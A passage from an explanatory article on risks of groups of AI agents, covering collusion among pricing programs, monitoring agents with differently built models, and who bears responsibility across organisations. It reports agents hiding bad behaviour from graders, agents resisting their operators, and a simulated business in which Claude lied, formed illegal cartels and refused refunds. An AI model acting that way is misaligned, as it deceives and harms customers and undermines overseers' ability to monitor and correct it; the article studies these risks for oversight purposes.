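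Limits on communication make a group of agents easier for people to follow, but they cannot prevent every kind of joint harm. The German pricing programs needed only to see one another's prices, and copies of one model can fail together without communicating. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with different AI models, ideally from a different family. He warns against relying on one more AI grader, because training that rewards agents for satisfying a grader may teach them to hide bad behaviour from it.

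Developers could also overcorrect. Agents trained to ignore their peers may fight over shared resources, and agents trained to resist manipulation may also resist their own operators. Anthropic saw something like this when it trained Claude to resist hostile agents. In a simulated business, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds. Anthropic removed that training, along with some business training, from a later model, and the behaviour disappeared.

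Responsibility is the hardest part to arrange, because it depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. One organisation may run all the agents, as OpenAI did, and can then change or stop any of them. Several organisations may share a marketplace or platform under agreed rules. Each can then stop only its own agents and needs the others' help with the rest. On the open internet, agents encounter unfamiliar agents, and no central authority governs them all.

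In the Delphi study, the experts held the developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, and judged users and the public most vulnerable. This division is workable for an incident inside one company, because the people who can stop the agents are easy to name. What should happen is much less clear when a shop's agent, a supplier's agent and a bank's agent together cause a loss that none of them would have caused alone. Their owners would need to agree beforehand who keeps the records, who may halt the exchange and who pays.
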